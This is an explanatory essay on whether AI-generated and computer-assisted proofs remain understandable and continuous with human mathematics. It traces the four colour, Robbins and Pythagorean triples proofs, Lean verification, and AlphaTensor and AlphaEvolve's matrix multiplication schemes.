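# Whether AI-generated mathematics remains recognizably human mathematics

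## The question and the computer proofs that first raised it (1976 to 2016)

In AI-generated mathematics, a computer program rather than a person supplies the decisive part, which may be a construction, a proof or a conjecture. Since 2022 such programs have gone from finding new methods for multiplying matrices to producing claimed solutions of famous open problems. Mathematicians worry about whether the results are correct. Separately, they worry about whether a specialist can still follow an argument that a machine found, explain it to a colleague and use its ideas on the next problem.

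Two terms help make the second worry precise. Mathematics is *legible* if a trained human can follow it and explain why it works, not just confirm that it is correct. It is *continuous* with human mathematics if it uses concepts and methods that mathematicians already have, or if they can readily connect it to those. A proof can have either property without the other. A billion lines of school algebra would be continuous but illegible. A short argument around an unfamiliar concept might be legible to anyone who spent a week learning the concept, yet connect with little earlier mathematics.

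The worry that computers might produce mathematics that is not recognizably human is half a century old. Between 1976 and 2016, computers helped settle three open problems with proofs that nobody could read in the ordinary way, and none of the programs used machine learning.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

The sum of consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 is always a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Algebra proves this in one line, since adding the next odd number to n² gives n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². A drawing shows why, with each odd number as an L-shaped border of dots that fits along two sides of a square of dots to make the next larger square. The algebra is enough to know that the pattern never fails, but someone who has seen the drawing could also have guessed the pattern and could look for its analogue in three dimensions.

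In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians mostly want the second kind of knowledge. He proposed asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics instead of how they prove theorems. He compared counting theorems to a mistake sometimes made by people new to computers, who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the printout. Understanding, in his sense, takes several forms at once. For example, he listed seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent, an instantaneous speed and the view through an increasingly powerful microscope. He remarked that the differences between them begin to disappear when someone translates them into formal definitions.

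Thurston also saw understanding as social. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes that needed an hour's lecture for analysts, and the reverse was true of other parts. In a 2010 post reproduced in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he wrote that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads understanding.

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the 1994 essay often forget why Thurston wrote it. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, so he was defending the soundness of his own proofs. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised the essay but answered that it described the sort of understanding a teacher might want to instill, and that it led away from the reliability of the written record.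 Their objection has force because mathematicians build on published theorems for decades. But a machine-checked proof can provide that reliability without providing the understanding Thurston valued.

On what philosophers call the Standard View, an ordinary proof is a sketch of a formal one, a chain of symbol manipulations under fixed rules, and it justifies a theorem only if somebody could in principle write out the formal version. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that correctness in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics. They cite Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that rules on the truth of any mathematical proposition. Rav thought such an oracle would ruin mathematics, because mathematicians develop their methods and concepts while searching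 for proofs. One can maintain that correctness is necessary, as many mathematicians would, and still accept that a bare verdict of "true" lacks most of what a proof provides.

Terence Tao gave the most practical version of the distinction in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a 2026 keynote at Stanford. He divided solving a problem into generation, verification and digestion. Generation means finding a complete proof. Verification means establishing that it is correct, which human referees or a program can do. Digestion means turning the correct proof into ideas that people understand, teach and reuse. When humans did all three, the stages were about equally hard, and a person who had spent months finding a proof had usually digested much of it along the way. AI systems have made generation and verification much faster, but not digestion. Tao called a verified proof that nobody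 understands "two-thirds of a proof". His test for digestion is whether someone can give a talk about the proof and take questions.

Human proofs can also need digesting. A questioner at the same event gave the example of Szemerédi's theorem. Its first proof was complicated and opaque, and mathematicians celebrated later proofs even though they established nothing new. Tao agreed with the comparison and added that the problem now is quantity, because a hundred such results would overwhelm the few people able to digest them.

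### The four colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that no two countries with a common border share a colour. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They then drew up a list of configurations (clusters of neighbouring countries) with two properties. The list is unavoidable, which means that any smallest five-colour map must contain at least one of the clusters. Each cluster is also reducible, which means that any map containing it can be shrunk, and a four-colouring of the smaller map can be turned into a four-colouring of the original. Since every map smaller than the smallest five-colour map can be coloured with four colours, that map could be too, so no such map exists.

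Alfred Kempe tried this in 1879 with a very short list, but eleven years later Percy Heawood found that one entry did not work. Appel and Haken's list had 1,936 configurations according to Yu and Jia (2025) in *Truth Without Comprehension*, or 1,834 according to John D. Cook in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*. Programs checked the configurations case by case.

Yu and Jia distinguish two concerns that mathematicians had at the time. One was that the code might contain a bug, and the other was that a truth no human can see for himself might not mean much. Later work dealt with the first by simplifying the proof and then, in 2005, by producing a version in Coq, a system that checks every logical step by machine. The second concern remains. Cook writes that everyone accepts the theorem, but no one has a proof that a person could read and then say why four colours suffice. Thurston thought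 the controversy had always been about this and had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that proofs are convincing, formalizable and surveyable. A proof is surveyable if a mathematician can read it from beginning to end and grasp it. Nobody can survey the Appel–Haken proof, because the part done by computer is too long. Anyone who accepts the theorem therefore relies partly on evidence that the machine ran as intended, which resembles the evidence physicists have for an experimental result. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians in which a revered genius, Simon, starts to settle hard questions by announcing that he has checked them himself, until "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in a proof. He argued that an appeal to a computer has the same form, even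 if there are better grounds for trusting the computer.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is not part of what makes an argument a proof. People need it to check that they have a proof, he argued, and checking in some other way would not change what a proof is. In the same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker denied that the computer had introduced anything new. They argued that a mathematician who does a long calculation on paper also relies on her calculations being dependable, which is an empirical fact that no proof establishes.

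Teller's position on verification has held up better, since the Coq version is another such way to check a proof. But surveying a proof was also how readers came to understand the theorem, and a new method of checking does not replace that.

The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* reproduce a complaint that Appel and Haken's machine produced only "a sequence of yeses". Other programs produce an object, such as a number, that people can verify without trusting the search that found it.

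### The Robbins problem

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "or", "and" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In 1933 E. V. Huntington showed that three equations define it completely. Two of them let one reorder and regroup sums, and the third is

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Shortly afterwards Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could take its place:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

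Every Boolean algebra satisfies the Robbins equation, because the left side simplifies to "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which is x. The open question was the converse, whether it implies all the other Boolean laws, including n(n(x)) = x. Robbins and Huntington found no proof, and neither did Alfred Tarski and his students.

William McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, reported that EQP, a program he had written at Argonne National Laboratory, had proved the Robbins conjecture. The proof built on human work from the early 1980s, when S. Winker showed that it would be enough to find two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). EQP started from the Robbins equation and the assumption that no such pair exists, and substituted equals for equals until it reached a contradiction. This took about eight days on one processor. Such a search is hard because two expressions can match in many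 ways when the order of their terms is free. Joe Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, counted 1,044,569 ways to match x + x + x to y + z + u + v. A rule of thumb in EQP cut these to 139, but it could also make the program miss a proof. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, quotes McCune's account of making many runs, looking at the output and adjusting the search, which McCune said was not a simple matter of "pushing a button".

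To verify EQP's result, McCune used it to guide a related program, Otter, to a fully detailed proof of the same theorem. A third program then checked the details. McCune kept this checker very simple so that people could read all of it even if they could not read the proof.

The proof is opaque even though it has only about fifteen steps. Some steps substitute long nested expressions for variables in ways no person would think to try, and a reader who confirms that these steps work still has no idea what they are for.

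In 1998 Bernd Dahn published a simplified version of EQP's proof in the *Journal of Algebra* so that mathematicians could follow it. Adam Grabowski drew on Dahn's version for a new formal proof in *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* (2001). In *The Robbins problem*, Louis Kauffman changed the notation of Boolean algebra until he could fill in and understand the steps. But according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*, every known proof as of 2000 was still based on EQP's.

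How much insight they got from it is debatable. In *Urquhart on Friedman on Urquhart on Corfield*, the philosopher David Corfield conceded that the problem was never important. He valued the case because it showed "a real mathematician" searching the program's output for meaning, which contrasted the drive for certainty with the drive for explanation.

Rewriting of this kind takes skill. In a recent example, *Human-understandable proof of 650 =⇒ x ⋄ y = x*, Bruno Le Floch (2025) works on a similar problem, in which a complicated equation about an operation ⋄ implies a very simple one. He first gives short names to recurring expressions. Then he proves a series of small results of the form A ⋄ B = A, chosen so that A and B become less and less related. A reader can see where the argument is heading, unlike in EQP's fifteen steps.

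### The Pythagorean triples theorem

A Pythagorean triple consists of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could say whether the whole numbers can be split into two parts so that neither part contains a complete triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that they cannot. They showed that such a split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7825.

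The first half of the result is a list of which number goes in which part, and a computer can check it in a second. It is an object in the sense of the complaint about Appel and Haken. The second half is a claim about every possible way to split 7825 numbers. Heule and colleagues gave each number a variable, true if the number is in one part and false if it is in the other, and wrote two conditions for each triple: at least one of its members is true, and at least one is false. They then used SAT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying all the conditions or prove that there are none. Removing the conditions that could not affect the answer left 3,745 variables and 14,672 conditions. They cut the problem into a million pieces, which 800 processor cores solved in about two days. They estimated that the job would have taken 300,000 processor hours with the solver's standard rule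 for choosing where to cut. They tuned the rule by hand, which reduced the time to 35,000 hours.

When a solver finds no solution, it can write out a refutation, line by line, for a separate program to check. Here the refutation came to almost 200 terabytes. Compression reduced it to 14 terabytes, still too much to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone with enough computing time can regenerate the whole refutation. They wrote that such proofs are "from a human point of view, a giant heap of random information".

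A person can understand one piece of the proof. In every valid split of the numbers up to 7824, 5180 and 5865 are in the same part, and 625 and 7800 are both in the other. Since 5180² + 5865² = 7825² and 625² + 7800² = 7825², adding 7825 to either part completes a triple. This explains why valid splits first become impossible at 7825, and a schoolchild could check the sums. But the explanation depends on the claim about every valid split, which is supported only by the computation.

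Heule and colleagues asked whether a human-readable proof exists or whether their enormous case distinction is the best there is. Yu and Jia point out that proof theory allows for the second possibility, since some true statements have no substantially shorter proof within a given formal system, but nobody has shown that this theorem is one of them.

Opaque proofs came well before machine learning. People made one of the three legible within a few years, while the other two are not seriously doubted but still lack a full explanation. Three cases are few to generalize from, but length seems to have mattered more than machine origin, since one persistent person can work through fifteen baffling steps but not 200 terabytes.

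### Four levels at which mathematics can be human

Machine mathematics can be human or not at each of four levels: the statement, the proof, the concepts used and the choice of questions. Calling any of these results human or inhuman as a whole would therefore be too crude.

A theorem's *statement* is what it claims. The Pythagorean triples theorem can be stated in one sentence that anyone who remembers some school geometry can understand. Its *proof* is the 200-terabyte file, so a result can be recognizably human in its statement and alien in its proof.

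*Concepts* are the notions an argument uses, and they determine how much a person can hold in mind. Thurston's example is the manifold, roughly a space that looks flat from close up. Before the word existed, a mathematician had to speak of coordinates near each solution of a set of equations, and of ten determinants, at least one of which was not zero. A machine might use concepts that people have not yet named, but the programs of 1976 to 2016 did not. Appel and Haken's configurations, for example, belong to a line of work that goes back to Kempe.

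The fourth level, the *choice of questions*, is easy to overlook because people posed all three of these problems. Thurston complained that the usual picture of mathematics as definitions, theorems and proofs leaves out where the questions come from. Early in his career, he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, although he thought plenty of good questions remained. He concluded that people had wanted to understand the subject themselves, and he had mostly been giving them answers. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) takes the story to show that the choice of a problem depends on a "contact of minds" between a mathematician and an audience. A machine that picked its own questions could produce true, readable theorems that nobody wanted.

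### How a computer checks a proof

Many of the machine proofs of the 2020s are in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs so that a computer can check every step. Rewriting a statement or proof in such a language is called formalization, or autoformalization if an AI does it. Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
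  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The top line is the statement that for natural numbers m and n, if m is even (hm) and n is even (hn), then m + n is even. The three lines below it are the proof. The first uses hm to get a number a with m = a + a, and the second uses hn to get a number b with n = b + b. The last gives a + b as half of m + n and uses omega to prove the remaining equation, m + n = (a + b) + (a + b).

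The words obtain, exact and omega are tactics, commands that tell Lean to build part of a proof automatically. They produce a longer, much more detailed proof in elementary logical steps, which the kernel, a small part of Lean, then checks. Only the kernel has to be trusted, because a sound kernel rejects any faulty proof that an error in a tactic produces. McCune's simple checker of 1996 followed the same principle.

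The definition of Even comes from mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that people have built in Lean. It has about 2 million lines, according to *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, student Apoorva Panidapu's account of the Stanford meeting where Tao spoke. The theorem above is already in mathlib, so an experienced user would cite the library instead of writing the three lines.

Formal checking falls a little short of the 100% guarantee of correctness that Panidapu claims for it, because kernels are software and can have bugs. Yu and Jia recall one in Coq's kernel in the early 2010s that briefly let false theorems through. A more common danger is that a statement is formalized incorrectly. The kernel checks that a proof fits the statement as typed in Lean, but people have to judge whether that statement captures what they meant. Tao described projects in which an AI returned a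 counterexample to a lemma because someone had formalized the lemma wrongly. Heule and colleagues faced the same problem when they translated triples into true-or-false conditions, and they addressed it with a 19-line translation program that anyone can read.

A kernel check also doesn't make a proof readable. In the example, omega confirms that the arithmetic is correct but doesn't show the reader why. This isn't a problem for a sum this simple. But early AI provers often produced proofs with hundreds of tactic steps, as Yu and Jia note. By 2026, some Lean proofs were too long for anyone to read.

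### Why the question matters outside mathematics

Some people who think about very capable AI systems hold what may be called the convergence hope: that sufficiently able reasoners, whatever their origin, would arrive at an ethics humans could recognize, and would act on it. Mathematics is a natural place to look for a precedent, because machines have begun to solve mathematical problems that defeated people, and people can inspect the results. If machine mathematics stays legible and continuous with the human kind, defenders of the hope can cite it as a case where reasoning beyond human ability still led to something humans could follow. The precedent is weaker if machine mathematics comes to look more like the Pythagorean triples proof. People also dispute how much agreement about theorems tells us about ethics, and that dispute depends partly on moral realism, the view that some moral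 claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants.

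## AlphaTensor's matrix multiplication schemes (2022 to 2025)

In October 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published results from AlphaTensor, a machine-learning program that searched for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications of individual numbers. The results are tables of small whole numbers. Anyone can check such a table without trusting the program that found it, just as anyone can check the list that splits the numbers up to 7824. It is harder to say what a reader learns from one. A useful human precedent is the table of the same kind that the German mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969, which other mathematicians have been trying to explain ever since.

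### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. In the school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices A and B, each entry of the product C comes from multiplying the entries in a row of A by the matching entries in a column of B and adding the results. The top right entry, for example, is c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Each of the four entries needs two multiplications, so the total is eight.

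Strassen's method multiplies two 2x2 matrices using seven multiplications. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) writes the seven products in the form below. The right-hand column gives their values for the matrices A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

| Product | Example |
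|---|---|
| p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 1 × (6 − 8) = −2 |
| p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | (1 + 2) × 8 = 24 |
| p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | (3 + 4) × 5 = 35 |
| p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | (2 − 4) × (7 + 8) = −30 |
| p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | (1 + 4) × (5 + 8) = 65 |
| p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 4 × (7 − 5) = 8 |
| p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | (3 − 1) × (5 + 6) = 22 |

The rest is addition and subtraction:

| Entry of C | Example |
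|---|---|
| c₁₁ = p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆ | 65 − 30 − 24 + 8 = 19 |
| c₁₂ = p₁ + p₂ | −2 + 24 = 22 |
| c₂₁ = p₃ + p₆ | 35 + 8 = 43 |
| c₂₂ = p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃ | 65 + 22 − 2 − 35 = 50 |

The school method gives the same four numbers. For c₁₂, the −a₁₁b₂₂ in p₁ cancels the +a₁₁b₂₂ in p₂, leaving the school method's a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The other entries work the same way, with more cancelling.

According to *A Rank 23 Algorithm for Multiplying 3 x 3 Matrices* (2026), Strassen's method saves one multiplication but uses 18 additions instead of 4. The extra additions outweigh the saved multiplication when the entries are single numbers, but the entries can also be matrices. One can cut a large matrix into quarters and treat each quarter as an entry. The formulas still hold because they never change the order of an a and a b (for matrices, AB and BA usually differ). Each of the seven products is then a multiplication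 of half-size matrices, which can be done by the same method. Adding two matrices takes one operation per entry, while multiplying them takes far more, so for large matrices the saved multiplications outweigh the extra additions. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* counts 1,073,741,824 multiplications by the school method and 282,475,249 by Strassen's. In general, the number of operations for n × n matrices grows like n^2.807 instead of n³.

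Schemes for other sizes also work recursively, which is why people search for them. Two rounds of Strassen's method multiply 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the standard method. A 4×4 scheme with 48 or fewer would give a lower exponent than Strassen's. For 2×2 matrices, mathematicians have known since 1971 that seven is the minimum. For 3×3, the best known scheme has 23 multiplications. Julian Laderman found it by hand in 1976, and nobody knows whether fewer would suffice.

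### A scheme as a sum of simple arrays

AlphaTensor worked on this problem translated into a three-dimensional array of numbers, called a tensor. For 2×2 matrices, the tensor is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 cells, with the four entries of A along one edge, the four entries of B along another and the four entries of C along the third. A cell contains a 1 if the product of its A entry and its B entry is one of the terms summed to give its C entry, and a 0 otherwise. The cube has eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the school method. For 4×4 matrices, the tensor has 4,096 cells, of which 64 contain a 1.

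Each multiplication in a scheme corresponds to a pattern in the cube, described by three lists of numbers, u, v and w. The list u gives how much of each a goes into the first bracket, v gives how much of each b goes into the second, and w gives how much of the result goes into each c. The value in a cell is the product of the three numbers for its row, column and depth. Strassen's p₁, for example, multiplies a₁₁ by b₁₂ − b₂₂ and goes into both c₁₂ and c₂₂. It puts a 1 in the cells (a₁₁, b₁₂, c₁₂) and (a₁₁, b₁₂, c₂₂), and a −1 in (a₁₁, b₂₂, c₁₂) and (a₁₁, b₂₂, c₂₂). Only the first of these four numbers belongs in the final cube, so the other products have to cancel the rest. Strassen found seven such patterns that add up to the right cube.

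An array's rank is the smallest number of patterns that add up to it. People have known quick ways to compute the rank of ordinary two-way matrices for over two centuries. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* that the problem is NP-hard for three-way arrays, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases and most experts doubt that one exists. Checking a proposed set of patterns is straightforward, since one only has to add them up and compare the result with the array cell by cell.

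### A game for one player

Fawzi and colleagues turned the search into a game that starts with the full matrix multiplication array. On each move, the player chooses three lists u, v and w, with entries from a small set such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and subtracts the corresponding pattern from the array. The player tries to reach an array of zeros in as few moves as possible. If the player succeeds, the subtracted patterns add up to the starting array, so the moves give a correct scheme with one multiplication per move. Each move earns a reward of −1, and a player who runs out of moves also receives a penalty based on an estimate of how many patterns it would take to clear what is left.

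At most interesting sizes, a player of the game has more than a trillion possible moves each turn, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. AlphaTensor adapts AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. A neural network takes the current array, samples promising moves and estimates how many more moves the game will need. A tree search then looks ahead through sequences of these moves, concentrating on the branches with the best estimates, and chooses the next move. Finished games become training data for the network.

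Two additions mattered a great deal. First, Fawzi and colleagues trained the network on a large set of arrays with known solutions, alongside its own games. They made these arrays by adding up randomly chosen patterns, which is much easier than breaking an array into patterns. Combining the two kinds of training worked much better than either alone, even though the random arrays had different properties from the ones that represent matrix multiplication. Second, they rewrote the starting array in randomly chosen coordinates before each game. This keeps the rank the same, and a solution in the new coordinates translates back into the old ones, so the network got more varied games about the same problem.

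Fawzi and colleagues trained a single network on all sizes up to 5×5. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) says the training took one week on 64 of Google's specialised chips, and notes that the team does not report how long the trained program had to run to find its schemes.

### What people gave AlphaTensor

DeepMind (2022) described AlphaTensor as starting "without any knowledge about existing matrix multiplication algorithms". This is a fair description of its training examples, which did not include Strassen's scheme, Laderman's scheme or any human mathematical writing. AlphaTensor is therefore a rare case of machine mathematics that was not learned from human solutions.

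People supplied much else. The translation into three-way arrays came from decades of earlier work. DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules of the game, chose the permitted coefficients and decided that a good scheme uses few multiplications. They knew that shuffling the slices of an array leaves its rank unchanged, so they designed a network that disregards the order of rows and columns. They knew about changes of coordinates. They also knew that the order of moves doesn't affect the result, and used this to get extra training examples from each finished game. AlphaTensor had to find the solutions, but people gave it a well-posed problem and much of what they understood about its symmetries.

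### What it found

AlphaTensor rediscovered the schemes of Strassen and Laderman. In Strassen's case, this is weaker evidence that the machine resembles human mathematicians than it might seem. Hans de Groote proved in 1978 that a change of coordinates turns any seven-multiplication scheme for 2×2 matrices into any other, so any program that finds such a scheme has found a version of Strassen's, however it works.

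The best-known new result was a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Fawzi and colleagues believed it was the first improvement on two rounds of Strassen's method in this arithmetic since 1969. Applied recursively, it lowers the exponent to about 2.778.

The scheme does not work in ordinary arithmetic. If two patterns both put a 1 in a cell that should hold 0, the 1s add up to 2, which equals 0 modulo 2 but not in ordinary arithmetic. For 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor only matched the 49 multiplications of Strassen's method. But it needed only 76 to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix, where the previous best was 80, and Fawzi and colleagues combined its small schemes into improvements for more than 70 larger sizes.

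AlphaTensor also found more than 14,000 schemes for multiplying 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic with 49 multiplications, no two of which are the same up to symmetry. People had previously known only one, which applies Strassen's 2×2 method twice. Strassen's method is essentially the only best scheme for 2×2 matrices, so people would have found it eventually. They used its 4×4 extension, one of thousands of schemes with the same number of multiplications, because they already knew the 2×2 case.

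*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaTensor's schemes for multiplying small skew-symmetric matrices by a vector led to a proved method for every size n. A skew-symmetric matrix is one whose entries change sign when reflected in the main diagonal. The new method uses about ½n² multiplications, where the earlier one used n². AlphaTensor can only output lists of coefficients for one size at a time, so presumably people spotted the pattern and proved the general method. If so, mathematicians could understand at least some of the schemes well enough to learn from them.

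### People and programs trade records

Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer soon improved on AlphaTensor's record for 5×5 matrices with a method that involves no machine learning. Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F_2*, explain how it works. Write a pattern as A⊗B⊗C, where A, B and C now stand for its three lists of coefficients. Whenever two patterns share a list, one can replace them using the identity

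A⊗B⊗C + A⊗B′⊗C′ = A⊗B⊗(C + C′) + A⊗(B′ − B)⊗C′.

Multiplying out the right-hand side produces A⊗B⊗C′ once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, so the two sides are equal. The exchange, which Kauers and Moosbauer call a flip, turns one correct scheme into another. Occasionally B′ equals B, which makes the last pattern zero and leaves the scheme with one fewer multiplication. The search consists of making flips very fast, more or less at random, and waiting for patterns to vanish.

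Later researchers added a move that splits one pattern into two, which helps the search escape dead ends. Medley and colleagues proved that, modulo 2, these two moves are enough to turn any scheme into any other. A series of elementary algebraic steps therefore leads from the school method to AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme. Each step would be as easy to check as the identity above, but the whole series would probably explain no more than EQP's fifteen-step proof did.

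In 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole restricted the search to schemes with a certain symmetry and reduced the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices to 93. When Medley and colleagues wrote in September 2026, the modulo 2 records for 5×5, 6×6 and 7×7 matrices all came from flip searches. Their program, which makes over a billion steps per second on one graphics processor, cut the 7×7 record from 248 to 245.

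The next advance for 4×4 matrices outside arithmetic modulo 2 also came from a machine, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models write and revise programs. In 2025 it found a scheme with 48 multiplications over the complex numbers, which include i, the square root of −1. This scheme may not have been the first, since Dumas and colleagues note that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result. He obtained it with a standard technique for fitting equations numerically and published it in 2024.

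The complex numbers were an inconvenience because most applications use real numbers or fractions. Dumas and colleagues suspected that i appeared only because of the choice of coordinates. They illustrated this with Strassen's own scheme, where multiplying a single coordinate by i puts i's throughout his seven products without changing the underlying scheme. To find out whether the same was true of AlphaEvolve's scheme, they looked for its symmetries, meaning changes of coordinates that only rearrange its 48 patterns. They found a group of 32 symmetries, which divides the patterns into one family of 16 and another of 32. The symmetries generate each family from any one of its patterns, so the researchers needed coordinates that removed i from only one pattern in each family and from four symmetries that generate the rest of the group. They found such coordinates, and the resulting scheme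 uses only whole numbers and fractions such as ½ and ⅛. It works in any arithmetic where one can divide by 2.

Nobody can divide by 2 modulo 2, where 2 is 0, and that is why there are two separate records for 4×4 matrices:

| Scheme for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | Everywhere |
| Strassen used twice (1969) | 49 | Everywhere |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Modulo 2 |
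| Kaporin (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex numbers |
| Dumas and colleagues (2025) | 48 | Wherever one can divide by 2 |

The records of 47 and 48 multiplications still stood in October 2026. That month, in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) reduced the additions and other fast operations in the 48-multiplication scheme from 315 to 204. The practical gain is small. By the leading terms of their operation counts alone, the plain version of the new method becomes more efficient than the usual variant of Strassen's at around a million rows, although their more elaborate versions need fewer operations.

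These tables don't show how fast the number of operations must grow for very large matrices. According to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, OpenAI claimed in an October 2026 paper to have lowered the exponent of that growth to 9/4 for complex matrices, and in a preprint of 24 November that no method can go lower. The previous best exponent was about 2.371. The argument for the lower limit is by contradiction. A faster method would make it possible to compress circuits that check lists for repeated entries below a known minimum size. The Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) adds that the Lean version covers only circuits without division and that nobody had announced an independent check. Kasanmascheff also mentions a rival claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei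 Sun that the true exponent is 2. Even if OpenAI's lower limit is right, it has almost no bearing on small matrices, because it requires only n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which comes to 12 for 4×4 matrices.

### How people came to understand Strassen's scheme

Strassen published his seven products in 1969 without saying why they worked. A reader could expand the brackets and confirm that the scheme was correct, but would still have no idea how anyone could have thought of it. In this respect, the scheme resembled the tables AlphaTensor produced, though it was shorter.

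The products look less arbitrary in a different notation. Describe each one by three selections: which entries of A it uses, which entries of B, and which entries of C receive the result, with rows and columns swapped for C. Now take these three selections:

- X, the top left entry
- Y, the top right entry minus the bottom right
- Z, the sum of the bottom row

Strassen's p₁ applies X to A, Y to B and Z to C. His p₄ applies the same three in the order Y, Z, X, and his p₃ in the order Z, X, Y. The products p₂, p₆ and p₇ are the three rotations of another trio. The remaining product, p₅, selects the top left plus the bottom right of A, B and C. A person who remembers the two trios can therefore write down all seven products.

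In 2016 Joshua Grochow and Cristopher Moore built Strassen's scheme from symmetries of this kind. Their construction, which Dumas and colleagues describe, also gives a scheme with n³ − n + 1 multiplications for n×n matrices. Others, including Christian Ikenmeyer and Vladimir Lysikov, have given conceptual explanations of Strassen's scheme. Explaining Laderman's 3×3 scheme took about as long. In 2017, 41 years after Laderman published it, Alexandre Sedoglavic showed that it can be derived from a variant of Strassen's.

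These explanations provide some of what Thurston wanted from mathematics, since they connect the scheme with other ideas and let people generalize it. They have not produced better schemes. Grochow and Moore's formula gives 7 multiplications for 2×2 matrices, but 25 for 3×3, where Laderman's scheme uses 23, and 61 for 4×4, where applying Strassen's method twice uses 49.

### A table of coefficients at the four levels

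The *statement* that 47 multiplications are enough to multiply two 4×4 matrices modulo 2 is as recognizably human as any other in the subject, and Strassen could have written it in 1969.

The table is itself the proof, and it is only partly legible. Unlike the 200-terabyte refutation, it can be followed completely by a patient person working by hand, because every step is a school-level expansion and there are few enough steps. But legibility also requires being able to explain why the scheme works, and a bare table doesn't help with that. For example, one product in the fractional version of the 48-multiplication scheme begins with a bracket containing all sixteen entries of A, with plus and minus signs in no obvious order.

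Dumas and colleagues got part of the way to an explanation by reducing the 48 patterns to two patterns and a group of symmetries. A lecturer could put that on a blackboard, so it goes some way towards passing Tao's test for digestion. But there is no good answer yet to why it is this group and these two patterns. Dumas and colleagues write that the structural origins of such symmetries "remain unclear", including those of Strassen's and Laderman's schemes. Their list of examples is incomplete and does not mention AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme. The machine schemes are therefore roughly where Strassen's was for much of its history. They are certainly correct and partly described, but still lack a full explanation. Dumas and colleagues needed little more than a year to describe AlphaEvolve's scheme this far, because they could use tools that people had developed for Strassen's.

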